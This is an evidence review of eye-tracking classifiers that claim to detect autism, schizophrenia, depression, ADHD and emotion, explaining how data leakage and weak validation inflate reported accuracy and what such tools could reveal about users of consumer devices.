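*Eye-Tracking as a Screening Tool in the Early Diagnosis of Autism* (Tecar, Chiperi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 studies of children up to three years old. In most of them, autistic toddlers and infants who later received a diagnosis looked less at faces and people than other children. They also followed another person's gaze less often. When a film showed people on one side and moving geometric patterns on the other, they tended to look longer at the patterns. *The Diagnostic Potential of Eye Tracking to Detect Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Di Cara, De Domenico and colleagues, 2026) found the same reduced attention to people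 in 14 studies of under-18s, though none dealt only with teenagers.

Findings on pupils and saccades are less consistent. Tecar and colleagues describe some studies in which autistic children's pupils reacted unusually strongly to light and others in which they reacted weakly. Cilia (2021), in *Computer-Aided Screening of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, mentions a study in which students with many autistic traits made smaller and fewer saccades, and another in which autistic children made larger and more frequent ones. The two studies used different trackers and kinds of participants. A product that claims to detect autism from saccades or pupils alone therefore has less support from research than one that measures attention to people.

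Autistic people also differ a great deal from one another. *Atypical gaze patterns in autism are heterogeneous across subjects* (2021) compared 53 autistic people with 107 others as they watched two full sitcom episodes. The autistic viewers' gaze was unusual in different ways from person to person, so there was no single autistic pattern for software to look for, although each person's own pattern was stable over time.

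Tecar and colleagues combined nine studies to estimate how much less autistic toddlers look at people. They found a Hedges' g of 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.48 to 0.82, which researchers usually call a moderate to large difference. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-autistic toddlers spend an average of 60% of a film looking at people, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A g of 0.65 puts the autistic average 13 points lower, at 47%. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the curves overlap by about 75%, and roughly a quarter of the autistic toddlers look at people more than the average non-autistic toddler does. The best cut-off, halfway between the averages at 53.5%, would correctly flag 63 of every 100 autistic toddlers and wrongly flag 37 of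 every 100 others. The AUC would be 0.68.

The difference was larger (g = 0.91) in the two studies that showed people and geometric patterns side by side. Even so, the best cut-off would classify only about two in three people correctly. An AUC of 0.90 would require a g of about 1.8, nearly three times the combined figure. A test has to combine many measurements to get near that.

### Tests that use a fixed set of videos

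Jones and colleagues built such a test and tried it on 1,089 children recruited between 2013 and 2017 through clinics, paediatric practices and advertisements. They used 719 children aged 16 to 30 months to develop it (the discovery study) and another 370, aged 16 to 45 months, to check it (the replication study). About half of the children in each study were autistic. Every child took the eye-tracking test and was assessed by expert clinicians who didn't know its result.

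The children watched 14 videos of social interaction lasting about 12 and a half minutes in total. In the discovery study, Jones and colleagues picked out moments when most of the non-autistic children were looking at the same place and most of the autistic children were looking somewhere else, such as at a toy in the background. The classifier scored each child on these moments. This method uses far more information than the total time spent looking at faces, because a child may watch people for as long as others do but miss a glance or gesture that most others notice.

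The AUC was 0.90 in the discovery study and 0.89 in the replication study. Jones and colleagues fixed the cut-off and all other settings before the replication, so they did not get the second figure by adjusting the test to fit the new children. In the replication study the test still missed roughly 35 autistic children and wrongly flagged roughly 32 others. It produced no result for nine children because their recordings were too poor.

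The classifier's task in the replication study may have been easier than it would be in an ordinary clinic. Only 69 of the 184 non-autistic children went through the full observation that clinicians use to diagnose autism. The histories and screening results of the other 115 did not call for it, and many of them were probably easy to tell from the autistic children. The autistic children were also five months older on average, and toddlers' viewing habits change quickly with age. But the age gap in the discovery study was less than a month and a half, so age is unlikely to explain much of what the classifier had learned.

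*Eye-Tracking–Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis of Autism* (2023) reports another trial by Jones, Klin and colleagues, of 475 children aged 16 to 30 months at six US specialist clinics. The test did worse in this trial, with a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7%. Clinicians also recorded how certain they were of each diagnosis. For the 335 children whose diagnosis they were certain of, sensitivity was 78.0% and specificity was 85.4%. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be due to uncertain diagnoses, although children with a clear diagnosis are also likely to be easier for software to classify.

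The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the resulting device, EarliPoint, in 2022 to help clinicians in specialist centres assess children aged 16 to 30 months. The clearance did not cover screening of the general population, and Jones and colleagues designed their studies for children about whom someone already had concerns.

In the replication study, eye-tracking scores from the same recordings also accounted for 69% of the variation in the severity of the children's social difficulties, 63% of the variation in their verbal ability and 49% in their non-verbal ability, after a correction for measurement error. Someone who obtained such a recording could therefore also learn something about a child's language and reasoning.

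The geometric-preference test is much shorter and makes different errors. A child watches a one-minute film with people on one side and moving patterns on the other, and the test flags any child who looks at the patterns more than 69% of the time. In *Large scale validation of an early-age eye-tracking biomarker of an autism spectrum disorder subtype*, Wen and colleagues (2022) tried it on 1,863 toddlers.

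| Test | Children with results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social videos, discovery study | 711 | 81.9% | 89.9% |
| Social videos, replication study | 361 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Social videos, six clinics | 475 | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Geometric preference | 1,863 | 17% | 98% |

The geometric-preference test flags about 17% of autistic toddlers and 2% of others, so a flag is some evidence of autism, but the absence of one means very little. Wen and colleagues raised the sensitivity, the share of autistic toddlers the test flags, to 33% by also taking saccades into account. Only a subgroup of autistic children seems to have a strong preference for geometric patterns. A vendor could truthfully advertise "98% specificity" for a test like this, so a buyer should ask for the sensitivity at the same cut-off.

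Al Shaban, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Short Version Eye-Tracking Paradigm*, tested a shorter set of social videos on 236 children in Qatar, aged 1 to 16. The children watched 19 clips lasting about four minutes, and the researchers compared how long each child looked at people and at other things. The AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for their earlier ten-minute version. The researchers had kept the clips that best separated autistic from non-autistic children before, and the children watched more of them properly. But only 16 of the 109 non-autistic children had another developmental condition, such as a speech delay. Clinics need to tell autism apart from such conditions, and 16 children are too few to show whether the test can do this.

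### How a classifier can score 99%

Some papers report far higher figures than any of these trials. Many use recordings that Cilia's team in France made of 59 children, 29 of them autistic, with an average age of about eight. The children looked at photographs and videos, and the team turned the recordings into 547 scanpath images, about nine per child. Each shows the path of the gaze as a line, with shading for its speed. The team published the images for other researchers to use.

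Cilia trained a neural network on these images and reached an accuracy of about 90%. When the team repeated the test with all of each child's images in either the training set or the test set, accuracy fell to about 71%. Since 60% of the images came from non-autistic children, labeling every image "not autistic" would have been 60% accurate.

The network may have recognised individual children, as a stress classifier can recognise its volunteers. An invented example shows how much accuracy this can add. Six children, three of them autistic, have nine images each. A developer shuffles the 54 images and uses 36 for training and 18 for testing, so on average each child has six images in the training set and three in the test set. Suppose the software learns nothing about autism but can tell whose image it is looking at 80% of the time, perhaps because one child's line always sits too far to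 the left after a poor calibration and another child keeps returning to the centre of the screen. The software labels those 80% correctly and guesses the rest, getting half of them right, so its accuracy is 80% plus 10%, or 90%. For a child who wasn't in the training set, it could only guess, and its accuracy would be 50%.

The stable personal patterns among the sitcom viewers suggest that real software could do this too. Cilia's classifier did better than chance on new children, so it had probably learned something about autism as well. But each round of that stricter test covered only about 20 children, so even the 71% is uncertain.

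Jaradat, Wedyan and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Diagnose Autism Based on Eye Tracking Technology*, reported 98.0% accuracy on 534 of the scanpath images and cited another team's 99.8% on the same collection. They don't say whether they kept each child's images together, and another step could have caused a similar problem. To get more training material, they rotated and flipped the images, producing 3,761 in total, about seven versions of each. The paper describes this step before it describes setting aside 20% of the images for testing. If they worked in that order, nearly every test image had a rotated or flipped copy in the training set. Without the extra versions, accuracy was 69.0%. Extra training images can legitimately improve a classifier, but a gain of 29 percentage points is a reason to ask whether the developer made the copies before setting aside the test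 images.

The evidence of mixing is stronger for *Diagnosing autism spectrum disorder based on eye tracking technology* (Al-Adhaileh, Alsubari and colleagues, 2025), which reported 99.78%. The study used the numerical recordings from 59 children instead of the images. It split about a million gaze samples into five parts and tested on each in turn. Every part contained exactly 138,173 samples from non-autistic children and 71,542 from autistic ones. Children's recordings differ in length, so five groups of whole children would almost never match exactly. The researchers must have divided the individual samples, which puts practically every child in both the training and test sets. The tracker took 60 samples a second, so the training set often included samples taken a sixtieth of a second before and after a test sample.

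Two other details make the 99.78% even less believable. The software judged each sample separately, so it was supposedly diagnosing autism from where a child's eyes pointed at a single instant. Its inputs also included the child's score on the Childhood Autism Rating Scale, a psychologist's rating of how strongly a child shows signs of autism. In Cilia's description of what appears to be the same group, all 30 non-autistic children had the lowest possible score, 15, while the autistic children averaged about 33. The software could have got almost every answer right from that score alone.

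A 2019 contest produced much lower figures. The organisers published recordings of children aged 5 to 12 looking at photographs of everyday scenes, but kept the labels of the test recordings secret so entrants could not adjust their software to fit them. Liaqat, Wu and colleagues later improved on their contest entry and reached 62% accuracy on the test recordings, where guessing would score about 50% (*Predicting ASD Diagnosis in Children with Synthetic and Image-based Eye Gaze Data*, 2021).

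The 62% figure doesn't establish the true accuracy of eye tracking for autism or show that higher figures are errors. Liaqat and colleagues' software had to decide from one child's three-second look at one picture, while the trials with toddlers used minutes of video. Liaqat and colleagues also don't say whether the children in the secret test were new to the software. If the software's mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 25 pictures would be right nearly nine times in ten. They probably aren't, because a child whose gaze looks typical in one picture is likely to look typical in the next. The software did almost as well from the gaze path alone as it did when it also had the picture, so withholding what was on the screen would not have protected these children's privacy much.

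### What happens when researchers retest a classifier

Franco, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided autism diagnosis using visual attention models and eye-tracking*, retested a classifier their own group had published. It predicts where autistic and non-autistic viewers will look in each part of a video, based on features such as colour, movement and faces, and compares a child's actual gaze with both predictions. Each part counts as one vote, and the majority decides the label. The original version, developed with 106 people aged 3 to 18, had an AUC of 0.82.

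Franco and colleagues recruited 77 new participants and showed them a different video, again with children on one side and geometric patterns on the other. The AUC fell to 0.56, hardly better than guessing. When they retrained the classifier on the new recordings, it reached 0.71. Even that may be too high, because they describe splitting the video's images, rather than the participants, between training and testing. A different algorithm scored 0.95 on the old recordings and 0.74 on the new ones, so a vendor could report a much higher score by choosing which dataset to quote.

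The people and the video changed at the same time, so the study can't show which of the two caused the fall to 0.56. Franco and colleagues attribute it to the new video, which had fewer people in its social scenes, brighter colours in its patterns and less movement. If they are right, a classifier of this kind works only with its developers' video or a very similar one.

Newer methods may work better. AlZain, Rokaya and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Autism Diagnosis Across Ages Using Eye-Tracking and Temporal Transformer Models*, analysed the order and timing of gaze instead of averages, and reported an AUC of 0.91 on their main dataset and 0.85 on another. They call the second test "transfer learning", which often means training the software further on the new data. A buyer should ask whether they did this, because a product that needs labelled recordings from every new setting is much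 less useful than one that doesn't.

This dependence on the video gives users of the relaxation app some protection. They wander through a virtual forest with few faces in it, and each of them looks at something different. The classifiers described here would get little useful data from this, and most of their developers tested them on children. But an app could easily show every user the same welcome film of people talking, which would give its developer a short version of the clinic's test. The geometric-preference film takes only a minute. Reviewers of such a product should therefore check whether all users watch the same footage while the app tracks their eyes.

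## Judging claims to detect schizophrenia, depression and ADHD

Schizophrenia involves delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, and usually begins in late adolescence or early adulthood. Psychiatrists diagnose it from interviews and observation, because no laboratory test exists. Researchers have looked for signs of it in the eyes since at least 1908, when Diefendorf and Dodge published photographic records of psychiatric patients' eye movements. Research on schizophrenia has gone much further than research on depression or ADHD, and it shows what tends to happen to striking results when researchers retest them.

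### Following a dot, holding a gaze, looking at pictures

Most studies of schizophrenia use three set tasks, which Morita, Miura and colleagues (2019) describe in *Eye movement characteristics in schizophrenia*. In one, the pursuit task, people follow a moving dot with their eyes. Healthy people's eyes keep up with the dot, but patients' eyes often move more slowly, fall behind, and then make a saccade to catch up. If the dot moves at 20°/s and the eyes at 17°/s, the gaze is 1.5° behind after half a second.

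In the fixation task, people keep looking at a point while a distracting mark appears to its left or right. Patients find it harder to stop their eyes from jumping to the mark, so their fixations are shorter. In a harder version, the antisaccade task, people must look in the opposite direction from the mark. The average patient differs from the average healthy person on this task by about one standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves, the best cut-off would still misclassify 31 of every 100 people in each group.

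In free viewing, where people look at pictures as they like, healthy people's gaze spreads over the whole picture, while the gaze of people with schizophrenia stays within a smaller area and travels a shorter distance. Wolf, Ueda and Hirano (2021), in *Recent updates of eye movement abnormalities in patients with schizophrenia*, add that patients tend to avoid the most informative parts of faces.

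The relaxation app's drifting lantern would become a pursuit task if the app asked every user to follow it along the same path, for example as a breathing exercise. A reviewer should look for such exercises.

### From "exceptional accuracy" to 18 patients out of 30

Benson, Beedie and colleagues (2012) combined the three tasks in *Simple Viewing Tests Can Detect Eye Movement Abnormalities* and claimed "exceptional accuracy" in telling patients from healthy people. They trained their software on 55 measures from 88 patients and 88 healthy people, and Morita and colleagues give the resulting accuracy as 98.3%. Ten years later, some of the same researchers wrote that the 2012 software had distinguished new patients from healthy people with around 80% accuracy. That is about 20 mistakes per 100 people, compared with about 2 at the earlier figure.

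Psychiatrists have to tell one disorder from another, which is also harder than telling patients from healthy volunteers. John Krystal, the editor of the journal that published the study, made this point in the University of Aberdeen's *New study shows eye movement tests accurately detect schizophrenia*. Benson thought the problem was largely solved. Psychiatric News' *Can New Eye Test Detect Schizophrenia* (2012) quotes him as saying that the model could already distinguish bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and usually depression, from schizophrenia with "around 95 percent accuracy". A companion article in Psychiatric News (2012) reported that his group was surveying the market and looking for venture capital.

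In 2022 the group published a proper test of that claim, *Eye Movement Patterns Can Distinguish Schizophrenia From the Major Affective Disorders* (St Clair, MacLennan and colleagues). It used recordings of 672 people made over 12 years. Clinicians had diagnosed the patients, and the research team confirmed each diagnosis with a structured interview. The team trained the software on 98 eye-movement measures, plus sex, from 539 people, then used it to sort the other 133 into four groups. The table shows the results.

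| Actual group | Labelled healthy | Labelled schizophrenia | Labelled bipolar | Labelled depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 35 |
| Schizophrenia | 4 | 18 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Bipolar disorder | 4 | 5 | 17 | 9 | 35 |
| Depression | 6 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 33 |

The software correctly identified 18 of the 30 people with schizophrenia, a sensitivity of 60%. It also wrongly labelled 15 of the 103 others as having schizophrenia, a specificity of 85%. Of the 33 people it labelled as having schizophrenia, 18 (55%) had it.

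St Clair and colleagues conclude that eye movements can identify schizophrenia with around 80% accuracy. This matches the counts in their table, where the software was right about 18 patients with schizophrenia and 88 people without it, or 106 of the 133 people. But software that never diagnosed schizophrenia would have been right about 103 of them, or 77%. For depression, the software was right about 100 of the 133, the same number as if it had never diagnosed depression.

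The software still put 73 of the 133 people (55%) in the right group, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its AUC for distinguishing people with schizophrenia from everyone else was 0.85.

The 95% claim about bipolar disorder fared worse. The AUC for distinguishing it from schizophrenia was 0.82, and the software correctly labeled only 35 of the 65 people who had one of the two disorders. It gave eight the other disorder's label and classified the remaining 22 as healthy or depressed.

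The first row of the table may matter most for privacy, because the software gave 15 of the 35 healthy people a psychiatric diagnosis. St Clair and colleagues examined the seven it labelled as having schizophrenia and found some oddity in four, such as astigmatism, restlessness, trouble with calibration or a "very odd personality". They looked for these oddities only in people the software had misdiagnosed, so they may have been as common among the rest. Astigmatism, restlessness and poor calibration will also be common among people who use a headset at home.

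St Clair and colleagues then tried the software on 60 patients from Munich and 184 other healthy people from Scotland. It correctly identified 58% of the patients and wrongly labelled 9% of the healthy people as having schizophrenia, much as before. But it gave 37% of the healthy people some psychiatric label. They call this test only partly external, because staff from Aberdeen had recorded the Munich patients using the same procedure, and the group had published on those patients before. The test included nobody with bipolar disorder or depression.

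### Could the software have detected drugs or age?

Almost all the patients with schizophrenia were taking antipsychotic drugs, compared with only 30% of those with bipolar disorder. If the drugs alter eye movements, the software may have detected the treatment rather than the disorder. St Clair and colleagues reply that medication explained only 3.3% of the variation in the eye measures, and that a few unmedicated patients in their earlier work had eye movements like those of the other patients.

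Drugs explain 3.3% of the variation across all 98 measures, but a classifier can rely on the few measures that drugs affect most, so drugs could influence its results more than that figure suggests. The importance of the 3.3% also depends on how much variation the diagnosis itself explains. If the diagnosis explains only 5%, a further 3.3% from drugs is a serious alternative explanation for what the classifier detects.

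Antipsychotic drugs can't explain the whole difference in eye movements between patients and healthy people. Diefendorf and Dodge saw unusual eye movements in patients decades before these drugs existed, and Morita and colleagues report that patients' healthy siblings do worse than other people on one viewing task. But the drugs could still inflate a classifier's accuracy. A classifier that partly detected antipsychotic use would be a poor diagnostic tool, and it would still expose something private about the user.

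Age is the other rival explanation. The healthy people used for training had a median age of 28, while the three patient groups had medians between 43 and 47. St Clair and colleagues added age to the software's inputs and found that the AUC for schizophrenia rose only from 0.85 to 0.86. They take this to mean that age mattered little, but if eye movements already reveal roughly how old someone is, adding age would give the software little new information. Matching the groups by age would have been a stronger check.

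Age can't explain all of the software's results, though. The patients with schizophrenia were only about four years younger than those with bipolar disorder or depression, and the software still separated them with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.84. Age could have helped most in separating patients from healthy people.

### The 93.3% study

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Patterns as Robust Biomarkers for Schizophrenia Identification*, report a much higher accuracy from free viewing alone. They showed 100 pictures for five seconds each to 40 patients and 50 healthy people in Shanghai. The patients averaged 11.2 fixations per picture, and the healthy people averaged 13.4. The best version of their software classified 84 of the 90 people correctly (93.3%), with an AUC of 0.96.

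The study avoids the mistake behind the 99% figures for autism, because no one's recordings were in both the training and the test data. The first group of healthy people differed in age from the patients, so the researchers recruited 20 more to narrow the gap. The average ages were then 32 and 35.

The figure still probably overstates the software's accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried eight types of classifier, each with several ways of condensing the measures, and 93.3% was the best result. With their new method of condensing the measures, the eight types ranged from 87.8% to 93.3%, a difference of five people. A standard classifier using the original measures got 90.0%, so the new method, which is the paper's main contribution, classified three more people correctly. The test data also influenced how many condensed measures the software kept.

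A shorter version of the test used 25 pictures and reached 92.2% accuracy. The researchers had picked those pictures because the software did well on them with the same 90 people, which favors a high score. The shorter test needs to be tried on new people to show how accurate it is.

There are other reasons for caution. The patients whom the software missed had more abnormal eye movements than those it caught, which is odd if it recognises abnormal eye movements. The paper's table gives the healthy people's average saccade as 133°, although the screen was only about 32° wide, so at least the unit must be wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for medication or test the software on people from elsewhere. They also included no patients with other disorders, so their result can't be compared with the four-way test of 2022.

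### Four disorders and one set of pictures

In *Gaze behaviors during free viewing revealed differences in visual salience processing*, Miura, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) combined recordings from seven Japanese institutes to compare 550 healthy people, 238 with schizophrenia, 133 with autism, 50 with depression and 41 with bipolar disorder. Everyone looked at the same pictures for eight seconds each. A computer model scored each spot in a picture by how much its colour, brightness and line directions made it stand out. The researchers then averaged the scores of the spots where each person's saccades landed.

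People with schizophrenia looked at more conspicuous spots than healthy people did. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, and it was in the same direction at all six institutes that could make the comparison. It rose to 0.97 when the model used only the directions of lines. This is strong evidence of a real difference, but the difference is too small to diagnose anyone. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would classify about 65 of every 100 people correctly using the full score, and 69 using line directions.

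The effect was strongest in schizophrenia, followed by bipolar disorder, depression and autism. Miura and colleagues note that psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) becomes less common in the same order. This suggests the measure tracks a symptom shared by several disorders, in which case a high score could never single out schizophrenia. The difference between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder on the full score was not statistically significant, but with 41 bipolar patients the study could easily have missed a real difference.

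The small effect in autism may be due to the pictures, which showed buildings, everyday objects, food and abstract patterns, whereas autism studies get their clearest results from footage of people. *Comparison of eye movements in schizophrenia and autism spectrum disorder* also found no significant difference between autistic and healthy people on the three schizophrenia tasks, though it had only 17 autistic participants. A product can therefore reveal one condition and miss another because of what it shows its users.

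Miura and colleagues found no link between patients' drug doses and their scores. Medication could still affect the scores, since a drug could have much the same effect at every dose. The researchers call for studies of patients who have never taken the drugs.

### Two depression studies with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about depression. In *Eye-Tracking Phenotypes Across the Depressive Spectrum*, Chen and Huang (2026) tested 183 people in Suzhou, a third with major depression, a third with milder symptoms and a third with neither. They did seven tasks, including pursuit, fixation, antisaccades and looking at emotional words and pictures. The best classifiers sorted about 90% of people into the right group, compared with a third by guessing. A more elaborate model reached 93%.

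*Altered oculomotor signatures of emotional conflict and valence processing in late-life depression* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 patients whose depression began after the age of 60 with 27 healthy people of similar age. Participants saw happy or fearful faces with the word "happy" or "fearful" printed across them, and had to name the expression while ignoring the word. The classifier for telling the two groups apart had an AUC of 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. It flagged 20 of the 26 patients and 18 of the 27 healthy people.

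The gap may come from the choice of task. Wu and colleagues used only an emotional task, but in Chen and Huang's study, emotional words and pictures contributed less to the result than the plain tasks of following, holding and shifting the gaze. Better equipment doesn't explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues recorded both eyes 1,000 times a second, while Chen and Huang recorded 60 times a second.

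Wu and colleagues also discarded some useful information. Their patients made about 2.7 tiny saccades a second while viewing the faces, and the healthy people made about 3.2. With the best cut-off, that difference alone would correctly classify roughly 60 of every 100 people. But the classifier received only the change in each person's measures between one type of face and another, which removes any habit that stays the same throughout, such as making fewer saccades. Wu and colleagues suggest trying the original measures in future studies. They trained on fewer than 50 people in each round, while Chen and Huang had about 155.

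In Chen and Huang's study, people needed a current diagnosis and a score above 17 on a standard depression scale to join the major depression group. The group with milder symptoms had scores of 8 to 17 and no diagnosis, and the healthy group had scores of 7 or less. Someone with a diagnosis and a score of 15 fitted none of the groups. Leaving out such people makes the groups easier to tell apart than the people a clinic or an app would assess.

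There are also reasons to doubt the 90%. Chen and Huang compared the three groups on 539 measures and found significant differences on 35, but about 27 would be expected by chance even if the groups did not differ. Only three remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. None of the 539 had a reliable linear relationship with the depression score, yet software that combined them predicted the score to within two points on average. The software could have done this by combining many weak signals or by using curved relationships that a linear test misses. But because it started with 723 measures of 183 people, it could also have found combinations that happen to fit those people and would not fit others.

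Chen and Huang took sensible precautions against this. They kept the test participants out of every step of training, including the choice of measures, and repeated the whole procedure five times. But each round tested only about 28 people, all from the same two clinics in one city. The study had no external validation, its medication records were incomplete, and it included no patients with other psychiatric disorders. The healthy people had a median age of 55 and the depressed people 41. This difference is unlikely to explain the clearest finding, that depressed people were slower to look at a new target, because eyes usually become slower with age and the younger groups were slower here.

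St Clair and colleagues provide a third estimate, from a larger group of patients. Their software recognised 55% of the people with depression, with a specificity of 82% and an AUC of 0.76. The task was harder because the software also had to rule out bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and most of the depressed patients had partly recovered when they were tested. An AUC of 0.76 would be a reasonable working assumption for set tasks in a laboratory until someone tests Chen and Huang's classifier on new patients elsewhere. None of these studies tested people under conditions like those of a phone app that monitors its owner during the day.

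### ADHD

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) makes it hard to keep attention on one thing, so eye tracking seems a natural way to detect it. Fujieda, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) tested this on 83 children with ADHD and 85 without, aged 6 to 17, in *Adjunctive utility of gaze-based indices obtained with Gazefinder for ADHD assessment*. Gazefinder is a Japanese eye tracker that needs no chin rest and records gaze 50 times a second. The children watched a 30-second classroom cartoon, with instructions to look at the teacher, and a 40-second video in which they had to keep looking at the centre as more and more distractions appeared around it.

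During the second video, the children with ADHD looked back and forth between the centre and the distractions 60% more often. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for some of the children also being autistic. Fujieda and colleagues accept that the measure may partly reflect traits that ADHD and autism share.

In a study by Fujieda and colleagues, the best classifier using only gaze had an AUC of 0.67, about the same as a conventional computer test of self-control (0.65). Adding age and sex to a selection of the gaze measures raised the AUC to 0.76, the figure in the paper's summary. But 87% of the children with ADHD were boys, compared with 48% of the others, so guessing "ADHD" for every boy and "no ADHD" for every girl would give an AUC of 0.69 without an eye tracker. More boys than girls receive an ADHD diagnosis, so it is reasonable to consider sex in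 a clinic, but a vendor shouldn't present the accuracy it adds as coming from eye movements. Buyers should ask how accurate the background information is alone. The researchers also checked the classifier on a group from a second city, but it had only 18 children.

Both videos came with instructions, so the study doesn't show what a device could learn from children who watch whatever they like. Tseng and colleagues addressed that case in 2013 with a method, cited by Miura and colleagues, that uses eye movements during natural viewing to classify people with ADHD, Parkinson's disease and fetal alcohol spectrum disorder (caused by a mother's drinking during pregnancy). Participants did not have to perform a task, so the method is closer to what a headset could do.

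### Which results held up

Researchers have repeated tests often enough to show a pattern for only one of these disorders, schizophrenia. One of the oldest tests asks people to compare two slightly different S-shaped figures and then look for any further differences. The examiner counts how many of seven regions the eyes visit in the next five seconds. Morita and colleagues report that this test did very well in a World Health Organization project in six countries, and less well in a later Japanese study of more than 500 people. The table lists it with the other tests that researchers have repeated.

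| Test for schizophrenia | Earlier result | Later result | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped figures | Sensitivity 89%, specificity 87% | Sensitivity 73%, specificity 79% | New instrument, many Japanese institutions |
| Benson and colleagues' three tasks | 98.3% accuracy | Around 80% accuracy | New patients |
| Morita and colleagues' eye movement score | 89.3% accuracy | 82.5% accuracy | 337 people, three measures in place of five |
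| St Clair and colleagues' four-way classifier | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 85% | Sensitivity 58%, specificity 91% | Patients from Munich, no other disorders |

The high figures fell and the modest one stayed about the same. That is partly because a very high first result usually comes in part from luck or from choices that suited the first group of people, and neither carries over to the next group. St Clair and colleagues' result probably depended less on these, because they trained on more people and held back a fifth of them until the end. Their second test was also easier because it used the same staff and procedure. Even the 82.5% should be compared with the 75% they would have got by calling everyone healthy, since 252 of the 337 people in that study were healthy.

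Differences between group averages have been much more reliable than diagnoses of individuals. Morita and colleagues describe a study of more than 1,000 people which found that pursuit was worse in schizophrenia than in other psychotic disorders. Miura and colleagues found the preference for conspicuous spots at every institute they checked. A company with recordings of many thousands of users could use differences of that size to guess slightly better than chance, even if it could not diagnose any one user.

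The 93.3% figure for schizophrenia and the 90% figure for depression have not yet been checked with a test like those in the table. A vendor who quotes figures that high should be able to name a second hospital where the finished classifier was tested, without further adjustment, on patients with other disorders as well as healthy people.

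## What the accuracy figures mean when a device watches everyone

A classifier that works at a second hospital can still fail in a product. In a hospital study, people follow a dot that a researcher shows them, and often a quarter to a half of them have the disorder. The relaxation app's users look wherever they like, and very few of them have schizophrenia.

### Phones that photograph the eyes

*PupilSense* (Islam and Bae, 2024) tested whether people's own phones could detect depressive episodes during ordinary use. An Android app ran in the background and took pictures with the front camera for ten seconds whenever the owner unlocked the phone or opened one of 35 chosen apps. The app cropped the pictures to the eyes and sent them to the researchers' server, where software measured the width of the pupil as a share of the width of the iris. This ratio doesn't depend on how far the phone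 is from the face.

Of the 38 people who joined, 25 finished. They filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, at the start, after two weeks and at the end. Islam and Bae counted a two-week period as a depressive episode if the person scored at least 5 out of 27 at both its start and its end. A score of 5 to 9 indicates only mild symptoms, so this label is much broader than a diagnosis of depression. The data contained 14 such episodes and 30 other two-week periods.

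On people who were not in the training data, the software had an AUC of 0.71. It caught 63% of the days in depressive episodes, and 64% of its flags were correct. Its accuracy was 76%, but always answering "no episode" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

Even the AUC of 0.71 is probably too high. It came from a version of the model that used nine measures, which Islam and Bae picked because they correlated with the label, apparently across all 25 people. If so, data from the test participants influenced the choice of measures. With all 48 measures, the AUC was 0.51.

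Some of the nine are also hard to believe. On mornings during depressive episodes, people's right pupils were larger than usual and their left pupils smaller, although a healthy person's pupils normally widen and narrow together. Islam and Bae could not explain this. Two other measures added up all the ratios from one evening, so they grew with every successful measurement. The averages were 2.76 during episodes and 1.72 otherwise, which probably means the software took about eight measurements an evening during episodes and five otherwise. It may therefore have detected how much people used their phones.

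The phones also often failed to measure the pupil. The camera started 15,995 times, but the software could measure a pupil only 8,299 times, and only 6,657 of those measurements were plausible. Of the pupils detected by an earlier phone method for measuring alertness, 89.3% were correct when participants took the photographs themselves, but only 10.7% were when the phone took them automatically. Islam and Bae think this is because people who photograph their own eyes look at the camera and hold still. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor's accuracy figure comes from photographs that people posed for.

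*MoodPupilar* (Islam, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same 25 people's photographs to predict mood. Participants rated how pleasant and how strong their feelings were three times a day for four weeks, and the software predicted whether each day's average rating was high or low. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high days and on low days, was 63% for pleasantness and 56% for strength.

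Guessing would normally score 50%, but five of the seven older methods tested for comparison scored 60% for pleasantness, even though their predictions had almost no correlation with the true answers. Software with no skill therefore probably scored about 60% in this test. The new software's correlation was 0.15 for pleasantness and 0.12 for strength, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weaker result for strength is surprising, because in the laboratory pupil size reflects the strength of a feeling more than its pleasantness.

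### Glasses that read emotions

Glasses avoid some of these problems because they keep the camera at a fixed distance from the eye. *Do Smart Glasses Dream of Sentimental Visions?* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair called EMOShip, with one camera facing the eye and another facing the scene in front of the wearer. When 20 people watched emotional film clips, the software was 80.2% accurate, but it had trained on earlier parts of the same people's recordings. On five new people it was 78.5% accurate. A version that used only the eye camera was 74.2% accurate on the original group and 70.0% accurate on the new people.

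Twenty people then used the glasses in daily life over about three weeks. EMOShip flagged 256 moments as emotional. The wearers agreed with 212 of them (83%) and found 43 others that it had missed. The trial produced only 531 minutes of recording, about 27 minutes per person, and the wearers chose when to put the glasses on. They also judged each clip knowing that the glasses had picked it, and agreeing with a suggestion is easier than naming an emotion independently.

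Shen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics*, inferred emotion from the eyes alone. Their glasses, EmoGaze, film each eye 500 times a second to capture the tiny jumps, drifts and tremors that occur during a fixation. In a study of 60 people, the software's F1 was 75.5% for telling apart joy, pleasure, sadness and anger in new people. Using ordinary measures such as fixation length and pupil size on the same data gave an F1 of 62.1%.

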